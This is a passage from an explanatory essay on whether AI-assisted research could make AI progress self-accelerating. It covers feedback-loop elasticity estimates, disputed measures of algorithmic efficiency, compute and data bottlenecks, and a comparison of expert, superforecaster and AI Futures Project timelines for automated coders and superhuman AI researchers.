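Their loop has three links. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, even with the same training compute. More capable models add to the total research effort, alongside people and the compute used for experiments. More research effort then produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. A 1 per cent improvement travels around the loop by multiplication, so the condition for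 self-sustaining acceleration is:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research, the same *λ*/*β* as in Jones's model, is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises after a permanent 1 per cent increase in research effort. If a company's staff and computing power stop growing, the product of the three numbers determines whether progress fades, holds steady or accelerates.

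The table shows how long successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency would take if the first took 12 months. It assumes that *β* is 1, so each doubling takes 2^(1−*s*) times as long as the one before, where *s* is the strength of the loop.

| Strength of the loop, *s* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 months | 16 months | 21 months | 28 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
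| 1.4 | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months |

Below 1, AI helps, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems. At 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in the bottom row infinitely many doublings would fit into about four years.

Ord takes the equation's prediction of infinite efficiency as a sign that it stops applying before then, and shows that the prediction depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real improvements come in steps, because a company has to design, train and test a model before it can help build the next. Suppose a system's capability starts at 1 and in each one-year step gains the square of its current level. It grows to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 in four years, but remains finite at every date. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after one year. Ord proves that capability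 can become infinite in a finite time only if the steps shrink towards zero quickly enough. Large training runs can take three months or more, so the steps are unlikely to shrink that way, though growth could still be faster than exponential for a while.

A loop strength above 1 also doesn't correspond to any particular level of intelligence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a different model, in which the threshold depends on the delay between research and deployment and on how quickly research opportunities run out. A mediocre system with easy problems left to solve could cross the threshold while a brilliant one with hard enough problems stayed below it.

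### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues use public data to make a rough estimate of the return to research, dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. The figure for effort combines staff, which grew two- to threefold a year at leading companies, with computing power, which grew about 3.3-fold. It leaves out the computing power used to run AI systems as researchers, because companies don't publish the amount.

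They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure how capability responds to algorithms. A 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so tripling efficiency adds about 7. They treat one ECI point as one logarithmic unit of capability, which gives an elasticity of 6.5. The estimate comes from comparing models' scores with their training compute, assuming that doubling efficiency is worth as much as doubling compute.

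If the return to research is 1, the loop reaches 1 when each ECI point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent per point. The loop is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6.

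Even the 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely exaggerated. People's labour is also only part of research effort. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, a fourfold increase in labour only doubles research effort, and the estimate for the loop falls to about 0.3.

But an average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If the first eight points brought no benefit and the last eight brought the whole fourfold gain, the recent response would be about 17 per cent per point and the loop about 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues say the response has been increasing, and don't rule out the loop crossing the threshold soon. Their calculation makes it unlikely that AI progress was self-sustaining throughout 2025 and early 2026, but can't show whether it had become self-sustaining by the autumn.

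### How progress can speed up without sustaining itself

AI can make progress permanently faster even if the loop stays below 1, provided that companies keep adding researchers and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues don't make the following calculation, but it follows from their model by simple algebra. Let *b* be the long-run growth rate of capability that people and compute would produce without any help from AI, and *g* the growth rate with that help. Growth in capability adds to research effort, which brings further growth of *s* times *g*:

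*g* = *b* + *s* · *g*

*g* = *b* / (1 − *s*)

A loop of 0.5 therefore doubles the long-run growth rate of overall capability, a loop of 0.6 raises it 2.5-fold, and a loop of 0.9 raises it tenfold. Algorithmic efficiency alone would speed up by more than this if training compute was also growing, because larger models also help with research. So a constant loop speeds up long-run progress in either capability or algorithmic efficiency by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *s*).

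Growth would accelerate for a time and then settle at the new, higher rate. If staff and compute stopped growing, *b* would fall to zero, and eventually so would *g*. The rough doubling of progress that METR reported at Anthropic is not evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, even if AI caused nearly all of it, because a loop of only 0.5 is enough to produce a lasting doubling.

By the same algebra, a company's progress might change quickly as it approaches the threshold. Raising the loop from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the long-run multiplier from 2 to 2.5, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the multiplier from 5 to 10. Small errors in measuring the loop would also matter much more near 1.

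Staff and compute also depend partly on AI, because better models attract revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops in a larger model, where the combined strength of all the loops must exceed 1 for progress to sustain its own acceleration. If the research loop had a strength of 0.6, the economic loops would need to add more than 0.4. Nobody has estimated the strength of the economic loops well, and companies now pay for much of their computing power with investors' money rather than revenue. Such acceleration would depend on continued investment, so it would not be self-sustaining in the narrower sense.

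### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

The return to research depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Researchers have to infer that rate, usually from how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. The estimates below come from Cunningham and colleagues, the two reports introduced after the table, and the paper by Ho and colleagues that underlies the ECI.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year |
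|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times |
| Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5 times |
| Pretraining, 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 | about 3 times |
| Running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 times |
| All stages of training | 3.5 times |
| Training, estimated from many benchmarks together | about 6 times |
| All stages of training, a later estimate | 10 times |
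| Direct comparisons of individual models | 2 to 400 times, median about 10 |

The estimate of 3.2 comes from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), and the estimate of 6 from Genewein, Franklin and colleagues' Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Ho and colleagues consider their direct comparisons quite unreliable because they had few suitable pairs of models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a wide range for the gain, 2 to 6 times a year, based on a single 2024 study.

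Some of the estimates differ because they measure different things. Estimates limited to pretraining miss the gains from reinforcement learning, which drove much of the progress after 2024. Estimates for recent models also rely on guesses about training compute, because companies have disclosed little about it since then. If a researcher overestimates how much compute a new model used, its algorithms will look less efficient than they are.

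The gains from better algorithms also depend on the size of the model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. They attribute 72 per cent of the gains, measured logarithmically, to replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which today's language models use, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help large models much more than small ones. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in ten years, but Gundlach and colleagues found that at small scales the gain could be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period.

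This finding counts against the idea that AI progress could explode without more computing power. Tadepalli calculates from the same work that algorithms became 6,930 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but that only a 2.6-fold gain did not depend on models getting larger. Most of the inventions would have been nearly useless to companies if they had never built larger models. Future inventions might have the same limitation, and then even excellent AI researchers would run out of useful improvements until somebody bought more chips.

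Cunningham and colleagues offer a possible reply. Companies were rapidly increasing compute, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that worked best at large scale and little reason to look for others. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have different incentives and might find different algorithms. This is plausible, but it can't be tested against the historical record because leading companies have never had to work with a fixed supply of chips for long.

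The disagreement over efficiency affects the strength of the loop less than it might seem to, because the estimate of algorithmic efficiency cancels out. Multiplying the return to research by the response of capability gives the number of ECI points that better algorithms add each year, divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the return to research would be about 2 instead of 1, but each doubling of efficiency would have to add fewer points. At 6.5 points per logarithmic unit, a tenfold gain would add 15 points a year, which is slightly more than the index's total recent annual growth and would leave no contribution from the rapid increase in training compute.

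The share of the index's growth that came from better algorithms matters more. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a little over half, but their range runs from about a fifth to nine-tenths. With growth of 14 points a year and the staff's fourfold productivity estimate, the central value again gives a loop of about 0.6, and the ends of the range give about 0.2 and 1.

### Experiments, judgement and data

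These calculations treat the elasticities as constant, but any of them could fall if one part of research slows the others. Experiments could do this, because even a million AI researchers could test few of their ideas without spare chips. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and experiments used most of the rest.

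How much limited compute would slow AI research depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how well research labour can replace compute. When they counted all research compute as the input, they got an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means labour can replace compute fairly easily. When they assumed that experiments had to be as large as frontier models, they got roughly zero, which means labour can barely replace compute. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments must keep growing along with frontier models. But researchers already predict some results from very small models, and AI might help them do so more reliably.

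The need for human judgement could be another limit. METR tested an agent on speeding up the training of a small language model and compared the cost of its improvements with that of human labour. The agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress nearly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. People continued to make progress at roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agent's results come from a single run, so the exact shape of its progress curve means little. Cunningham and colleagues take the slowdown as a sign that agents quickly use up the easy improvements, which would weaken the feedback loop even if companies ran many more agents.

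Anthropic's tests of research decisions point the other way. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview chose better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Choosing between next steps takes more judgement than writing code. But it is easier than deciding which problem to work on, which the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did badly.

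A limit of this kind can make an acceleration temporary. Suppose training requires two procedures that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that procedure ten times as efficient would reduce the total compute to 55 per cent of its former level. Further improvements could not reduce it below 50 per cent, so progress would nearly stop after a fast start. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, and they expect AI to help unevenly enough to cause some.

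Data may also become scarce. Chan and colleagues write that text on the internet is growing too slowly to support the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning can partly replace this text. Research on algorithms also provides quick feedback, since an experiment shows whether a change made training faster. In biology, a laboratory result might take weeks. A shortage of data could therefore slow progress in some fields without slowing AI research itself.

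### An acceleration in some abilities only

Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. Only the narrow capabilities have to feed back into research for algorithmic progress to sustain its own acceleration. In principle, AI could rapidly get better at optimising its own training while remaining poor at managing a project, running a laboratory or advising a patient. The wider economy would then not see a similar acceleration.

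They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would still reach beyond AI research, because answers in mathematics and much of programming are also easy to check. Skills gained in narrow work could also carry over to broader work. For example, a system optimising its benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost any job.

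The ECI draws heavily on mathematics and programming, so calibrating the loop with it mainly captures narrow capabilities. If the loop crossed 1 on that index, medical or managerial skills would not necessarily be accelerating too. A company that saw little improvement in broad abilities might still have a strong loop in its own research.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli, an economist at the AI governance research group GovAI, objects to models that combine the quality and quantity of AI researchers in one number, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks and gives AI two ways to improve. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.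 Doing a task better with the same amount of compute counts as greater efficiency.

AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly enough for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little compute for the tasks it can do, but the work that still requires people limits overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but a fixed number of chips has to be shared among them. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, and progress accelerates in the long run only if both returns are above 1.

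The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency grows by 0.92 natural-log units per year (about 2.5-fold) and research effort by 0.86 (about 2.4-fold), so the return is 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and no longer ones. He estimates how much work lies beyond a given length from the times people took on METR's tasks. In the fitted curve, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. After removing the part of horizon growth due to more training compute, and allowing for how easily one task can substitute for another, Tadepalli gets a capability return of 3.45.

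Both central estimates are above 1, but the inputs are uncertain. Tadepalli therefore drew 200,000 combinations of values from plausible ranges, and 49 per cent of them led to an explosion. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the draws. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85 per cent of the draws in the fastest fifth produced one.

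The efficiency return is so close to 1 that a single choice can determine whether it is above or below 1. Tadepalli averages four estimates, and one of them, for the part of past progress that did not depend on larger models, is close to zero. Leaving it out and keeping the relative weights of the other three would raise the return from 1.07 to about 1.26. Counting experimental compute as part of research effort, which Tadepalli treats as an alternative, would instead lower the return to 0.8.

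The capability estimate is less fragile, but its curve for long tasks was fitted to only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The capability return falls to about 1.4 if we either use the lowest plausible value for the curve or assume that tasks can't substitute for one another at all, and to about 0.5 if we do both. METR's tasks are also cleaner than real research, which would matter if models were improving more slowly on messy work.

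Cunningham and colleagues' loop of 0.6 is based on how strongly AI has helped research so far. Tadepalli's result seems more favourable to an explosion, but it is an estimate of where the loop would end up if past trends in efficiency and capability continued until people did only a tiny share of the tasks. At that point, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency would bring almost 1 per cent more research effort, a much stronger response than Cunningham and colleagues find today. Their return to research of 1 is close to Tadepalli's efficiency return of 1.07. The loop could therefore be below 1 now and rise close to it, or slightly above, as AI takes over more of the work.

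Tadepalli's model also omits the need for experimental compute, which could prevent an explosion that the model allows. The model could also miss an explosion, because it treats superhuman research judgement as just another efficiency gain. It therefore can't represent an AI that causes an explosion by choosing far better research directions than any person would.

### What only the companies can measure

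Cunningham and colleagues lack much of the data they need because companies keep it private. They can estimate reasonably well from public data how capability responds to algorithms. To estimate the return to research, they would also need to know how much compute was used to train recent models and how companies divide research budgets between people, experiments and AI labour. They have almost no direct evidence of how much a more capable model adds to research effort, so their 9 per cent figure relies on a staff survey. The missing data on AI labour may already matter a great deal, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

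Tadepalli's inputs all come from public data, often as a substitute for private data. The main estimate of efficiency comes from the prices of open models between April 2024 and November 2025, and the best closed models may have improved at a different rate. Anthropic has rated how far AI has automated each of 378 categories of its own research, but it published only the totals, so Tadepalli inferred the share of automated work from METR's tasks. Better data on efficiency would help most, because uncertainty about it accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the result, more than the other five inputs combined.

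Companies could directly measure how research effort responds to a new model by giving the model to some randomly chosen teams before others and comparing how much progress they made. Cunningham and colleagues ask for such a trial. They also suggest a separate experiment that randomly varies how much research labour and experimental compute teams get, to find out how well labour can replace compute. A cheaper way to study this would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

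## What forecasters and expert surveys say

Until companies run such trials, anyone who wants to know whether AI progress will sustain its own acceleration has to rely partly on forecasts. Forecasters can weigh evidence that no formula combines, such as a redacted assessment, a staff survey and a revenue figure, and events can prove a dated forecast wrong. But when a forecaster moves a date from 2030 to 2027, the change reflects their expectations and doesn't measure AI progress.

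Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers checked and revised. They conclude that too few forecasts have reached their target dates to show whose judgement to trust, and that people with similar training often interpret the same data very differently. They recommend using forecasts to plan for several possible futures instead of relying on one date.

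### What each forecast predicts

Forecasters who seem to disagree by decades are often predicting different events. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts several milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a *superhuman AI researcher*, an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Either milestone could arrive while AI is still poor at law or medicine. The group also forecasts *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

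"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no agreed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The research group AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has one question on "weakly general AI" and a stricter one that also requires skill with a robot.

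| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Every occupation automatable | 2098 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
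| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Lifland | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

### The AI Futures Project's change of mind

In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland brought their dates for an automated coder forward by about a year and a half, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In August, the AI Futures Project changed its dates only slightly but used a new method. It estimated how much AI was speeding up programmers and extrapolated until the speed-up was large enough for an automated coder:

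months remaining = *T* · log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Here *u* is the current speed-up, *U* is the speed-up that corresponds to an automated coder, and *T* is the number of months in which the speed-up's excess over 1 doubles. Kokotajlo's central values were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *T* = 5. With these values, the excess has to double 4.2 times to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and ends in spring 2028. But he considered 1.04 to be roughly the lowest plausible value for *u*. From that starting point, reaching *U* would take more than three and a half years, until spring 2030.

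METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the group's view much more. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario. In August, even the group's most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4 per cent.

On 10 November, every group member who made a forecast said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. In August, Kokotajlo had put it at 23 per cent, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's website. The group wrote the November update quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to affect the main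 conclusions.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulations consistent with METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in research judgement, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Rising research speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Anthropic staff's reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

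The group got the earliest date by running its model many times and keeping only the simulations in which AI's effect on progress matched METR's estimate. When it also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date was later. Both dates assume that METR's estimate is roughly correct, although so large an effect was very unlikely under the model before this filtering.

A surprising measurement should change a forecaster's mind less if such measurements are often wrong. Suppose that METR would report an effect this large 60 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. A forecaster who began at 4 per cent should then move to 20 per cent, because (0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.20. These error rates are invented, and a forecaster who already had doubts about the model should start higher than 4 per cent. The group suspects that its model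 was wrong but has not established why.

Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless developers slowed down. He also asks whether forecasters should react so strongly to a few points on Anthropic's index, and says much of this change should have come months earlier.

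OpenAI's second report on research acceleration came out eight days after the group's update. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). This is a reason to doubt that the whole field has sped up as much as METR's finding suggests, but it doesn't refute that finding, since Anthropic may have sped up more than OpenAI.

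### What larger groups expect

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, six months before METR published its assessment. The panel includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. The survey asked when more than half the panel would agree that AGI existed. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert put the chance at 25 per cent by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065.

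The widely quoted date of 2050 therefore leaves out the 20 per cent chance that the panel does not agree this century. Multiplying the 50 per cent chance by 0.8 gives a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50 per cent around 2057. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions.

The same experts forecast METR's 80 per cent time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. They expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. At that pace, it would double about every seven months until the end of 2026, then take two and a half years or more to double again. If it instead kept doubling every four months from 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours early in 2027. The experts' forecasts therefore imply a sharp slowdown. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028.

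On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is less than the four hours Naam gives but already close to the experts' forecast for the end of the year. The early result is weaker evidence about the date of AGI, because the panel's definition covers every non-physical occupation and METR's tasks mostly involve software.

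AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, but the 1,580 researchers had answered in December 2024, before most reasoning models existed. The median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. About 10 per cent of those invited responded. Portfolio reports that the survey probably under-represents researchers at leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its sample.

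The survey's other date, 2098, is a reason not to take either date literally. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply in 2042, it is hard to see which occupation would remain impossible to automate for another 56 years. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because the question was about what machines could do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported an even larger gap in 2023, when the dates were 2047 and 2116. People seem to imagine something different when they think about occupations instead of tasks, but AI Impacts doesn't know how much of the gap this explains.

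Metaculus users predict earlier dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, their median forecasts for general AI fell from about 50 years away to about five by 2025. On 26 July 2026, the site listed medians of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the stricter version. The 2025 figure is too rounded to show whether the medians moved over the following year. Users choose to take part, so their median represents people interested in forecasting AI rather than AI researchers.

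The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats a slowdown or plateau, progress at the current rate, and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible by 2030. It doesn't choose a date. This range is too wide to settle the dispute, but it fairly describes how much experts disagreed in early 2026.

### LeCun, Marcus and Ord

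Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that language models are the wrong kind of system to reach human-level intelligence, however quickly they improve. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman published on 7 March 2024, he estimated that a large model was trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, while a four-year-old had taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, 50 times as much. He thinks children learn from what they see how objects move and what their own actions will cause, and that text describes these things in too little detail for a model to learn them.

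He also argued that small mistakes accumulate because a language model writes one token at a time. If it made a fatal error on average once in every 1,000 tokens, it would write 1,000 tokens without one about 37 per cent of the time, and 10,000 almost never.

Reasoning models have weakened this second argument. They often write tens of thousands of tokens, which improves their answers because they can correct mistakes along the way. The argument about the physical world has held up better, since robots still fail at most household tasks. But people blind from birth reach full human intelligence, so large amounts of visual data can't be essential. LeCun could also be right about where language models will end up even if they continue to improve quickly in mathematics and programming.

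Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that deep learning systems are too unreliable. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he wrote that they work best when rough results will do and little is at stake, and that making them larger won't stop them from failing in unusual situations. OpenAI's records of real research work offer some support, since its agents got much better at long tasks in 2026 but not much more reliable on short ones.

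Marcus's predictions about mathematics were much less accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast the kind of mathematical progress that followed, Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". Unreliability is less of a problem in mathematics. A system that finds a correct proof once in 20 attempts is useful if a proof checker can reject the other 19, whereas one that gives correct medical advice that rarely is not. Marcus's criticism is therefore most relevant to work in which checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it.

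Toby Ord pointed out in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that, under a well-known scaling law, a language model's error falls roughly with the twentieth root of training compute, so halving the error takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Companies have kept progress steady by increasing their spending exponentially, and they can't do that for long. The four largest spenders expect to invest about $730 billion in 2026. If they continued to increase that 1.8-fold each year, they would invest about $7.7 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of current annual US GDP.

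Some slowdown in spending growth before then seems almost certain. Forecasters who expect an explosion think AI will find algorithms good enough to make up for the slowdown, so their dispute with Ord is mainly about how much AI is speeding up research.

### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

In recent years, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to become able to write simple Python code around 2027, but models may already have been able to in 2023. Respondents to the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major unsolved mathematical problem around 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate it.

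The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a forecast that proved too low even sooner. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14 per cent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. With so few problems, a model whose true success rate was anywhere from about 12 to 62 per cent could plausibly have solved five.

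Revenue also grew faster than superforecasters expected. Todd notes that they predicted a combined run rate of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026, and that the companies had already reached $100 billion in July. His own forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies looks too high, since the latest figures for the two largest total about $131 billion. Forecasters were mostly right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth. Most of their mistakes were about things that AI companies can improve directly.

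Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. Some people who expect human-level AI later still predict rapid gains on benchmarks but doubt that these gains bring it much closer, so accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle the disagreement over when it will arrive.

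The best-known forecast of an explosion has a mixed record. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might take over its own development. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events had moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. The scenario had correctly anticipated the rise of coding agents and had underestimated revenue. But China had not merged its AI projects, as the scenario had predicted it would, and American companies had secured their systems less well than predicted.

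An average over many predictions can hide a failure on the most important one. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that when the group graded reality at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, AI was speeding up research by only 17 per cent of the predicted amount. Most of the higher grade came from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The speed-up is what would drive an explosion, so reality was then far behind the scenario on its central claim. METR's November estimate, if right, puts reality ahead of the scenario on that claim.

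The group has also changed its dates in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a December update, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, partly because the group now expected less help from AI before then. Its willingness to publish later dates is some evidence that it isn't exaggerating to support its current call for a pause in frontier development, as critics may suspect. But forecasts that move years later and then years earlier within 12 months are unlikely to be precise.

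### A forecast that has yet to come due

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a small study from August 2025, surveyed eight experts and ten superforecasters on the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029. The median expert gave 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent.

The forecasters had to judge whether effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If computing power had grown fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute would have grown 12-fold a year. Fitting six years of that growth into two would require growth of 12³, or 1,728-fold, a year. If computing power still grew fourfold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 432-fold a year, about five and a half times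 as fast as before on a logarithmic scale.

METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic falls short of that, and it covers one company over a much shorter period. The estimate makes the superforecasters' 8 per cent look low, but the forecasts could still prove right or wrong. The sample was tiny, and METR treats the results as only suggestive.

The participants also estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration if AI were to outperform people on month-long, open-ended research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5 per cent. The experts gave such an acceleration a better-than-even chance only if a panel of their peers agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

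### Why agreement can mislead

Several of these forecasts rely on the same evidence. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues called METR's time-horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for predicting automated coding. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* cited the same trend among its reasons for expecting faster progress. If METR's tasks make newer models look better than they are, both forecasts will be too early. Because both use this trend, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they relied on separate data.

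Averaging forecasts helps little when they share a large source of error. Suppose each forecaster has a typical error of three years from the shared data and a separate error of four years from their own judgement. Each forecaster's total typical error is then five years, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Averaging 16 forecasts cuts the separate part to one year but leaves the shared part at three, so the average still has a typical error of about 3.2 years. If all the errors had been independent, it would have been only 1.25 years.

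The same problem can arise within one group. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations from time horizons, revenue and programmers' speed-up all gave similar dates for an automated coder. The agreement has some value because the three kinds of data are different. But the same few people chose the uncertain inputs to all three methods, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously chosen values that fitted their existing views. Kokotajlo had also based his doubling time partly on the opinions of Lifland and of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood.

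By November, the group's methods had even more in common. All but one of the dates in its comparison depend on METR's assessment, Anthropic's index or what Anthropic reports about its staff and tasks. More forecasts based on METR's report would add little, but comparable records from OpenAI and Google could reveal an error that all the current forecasts share.
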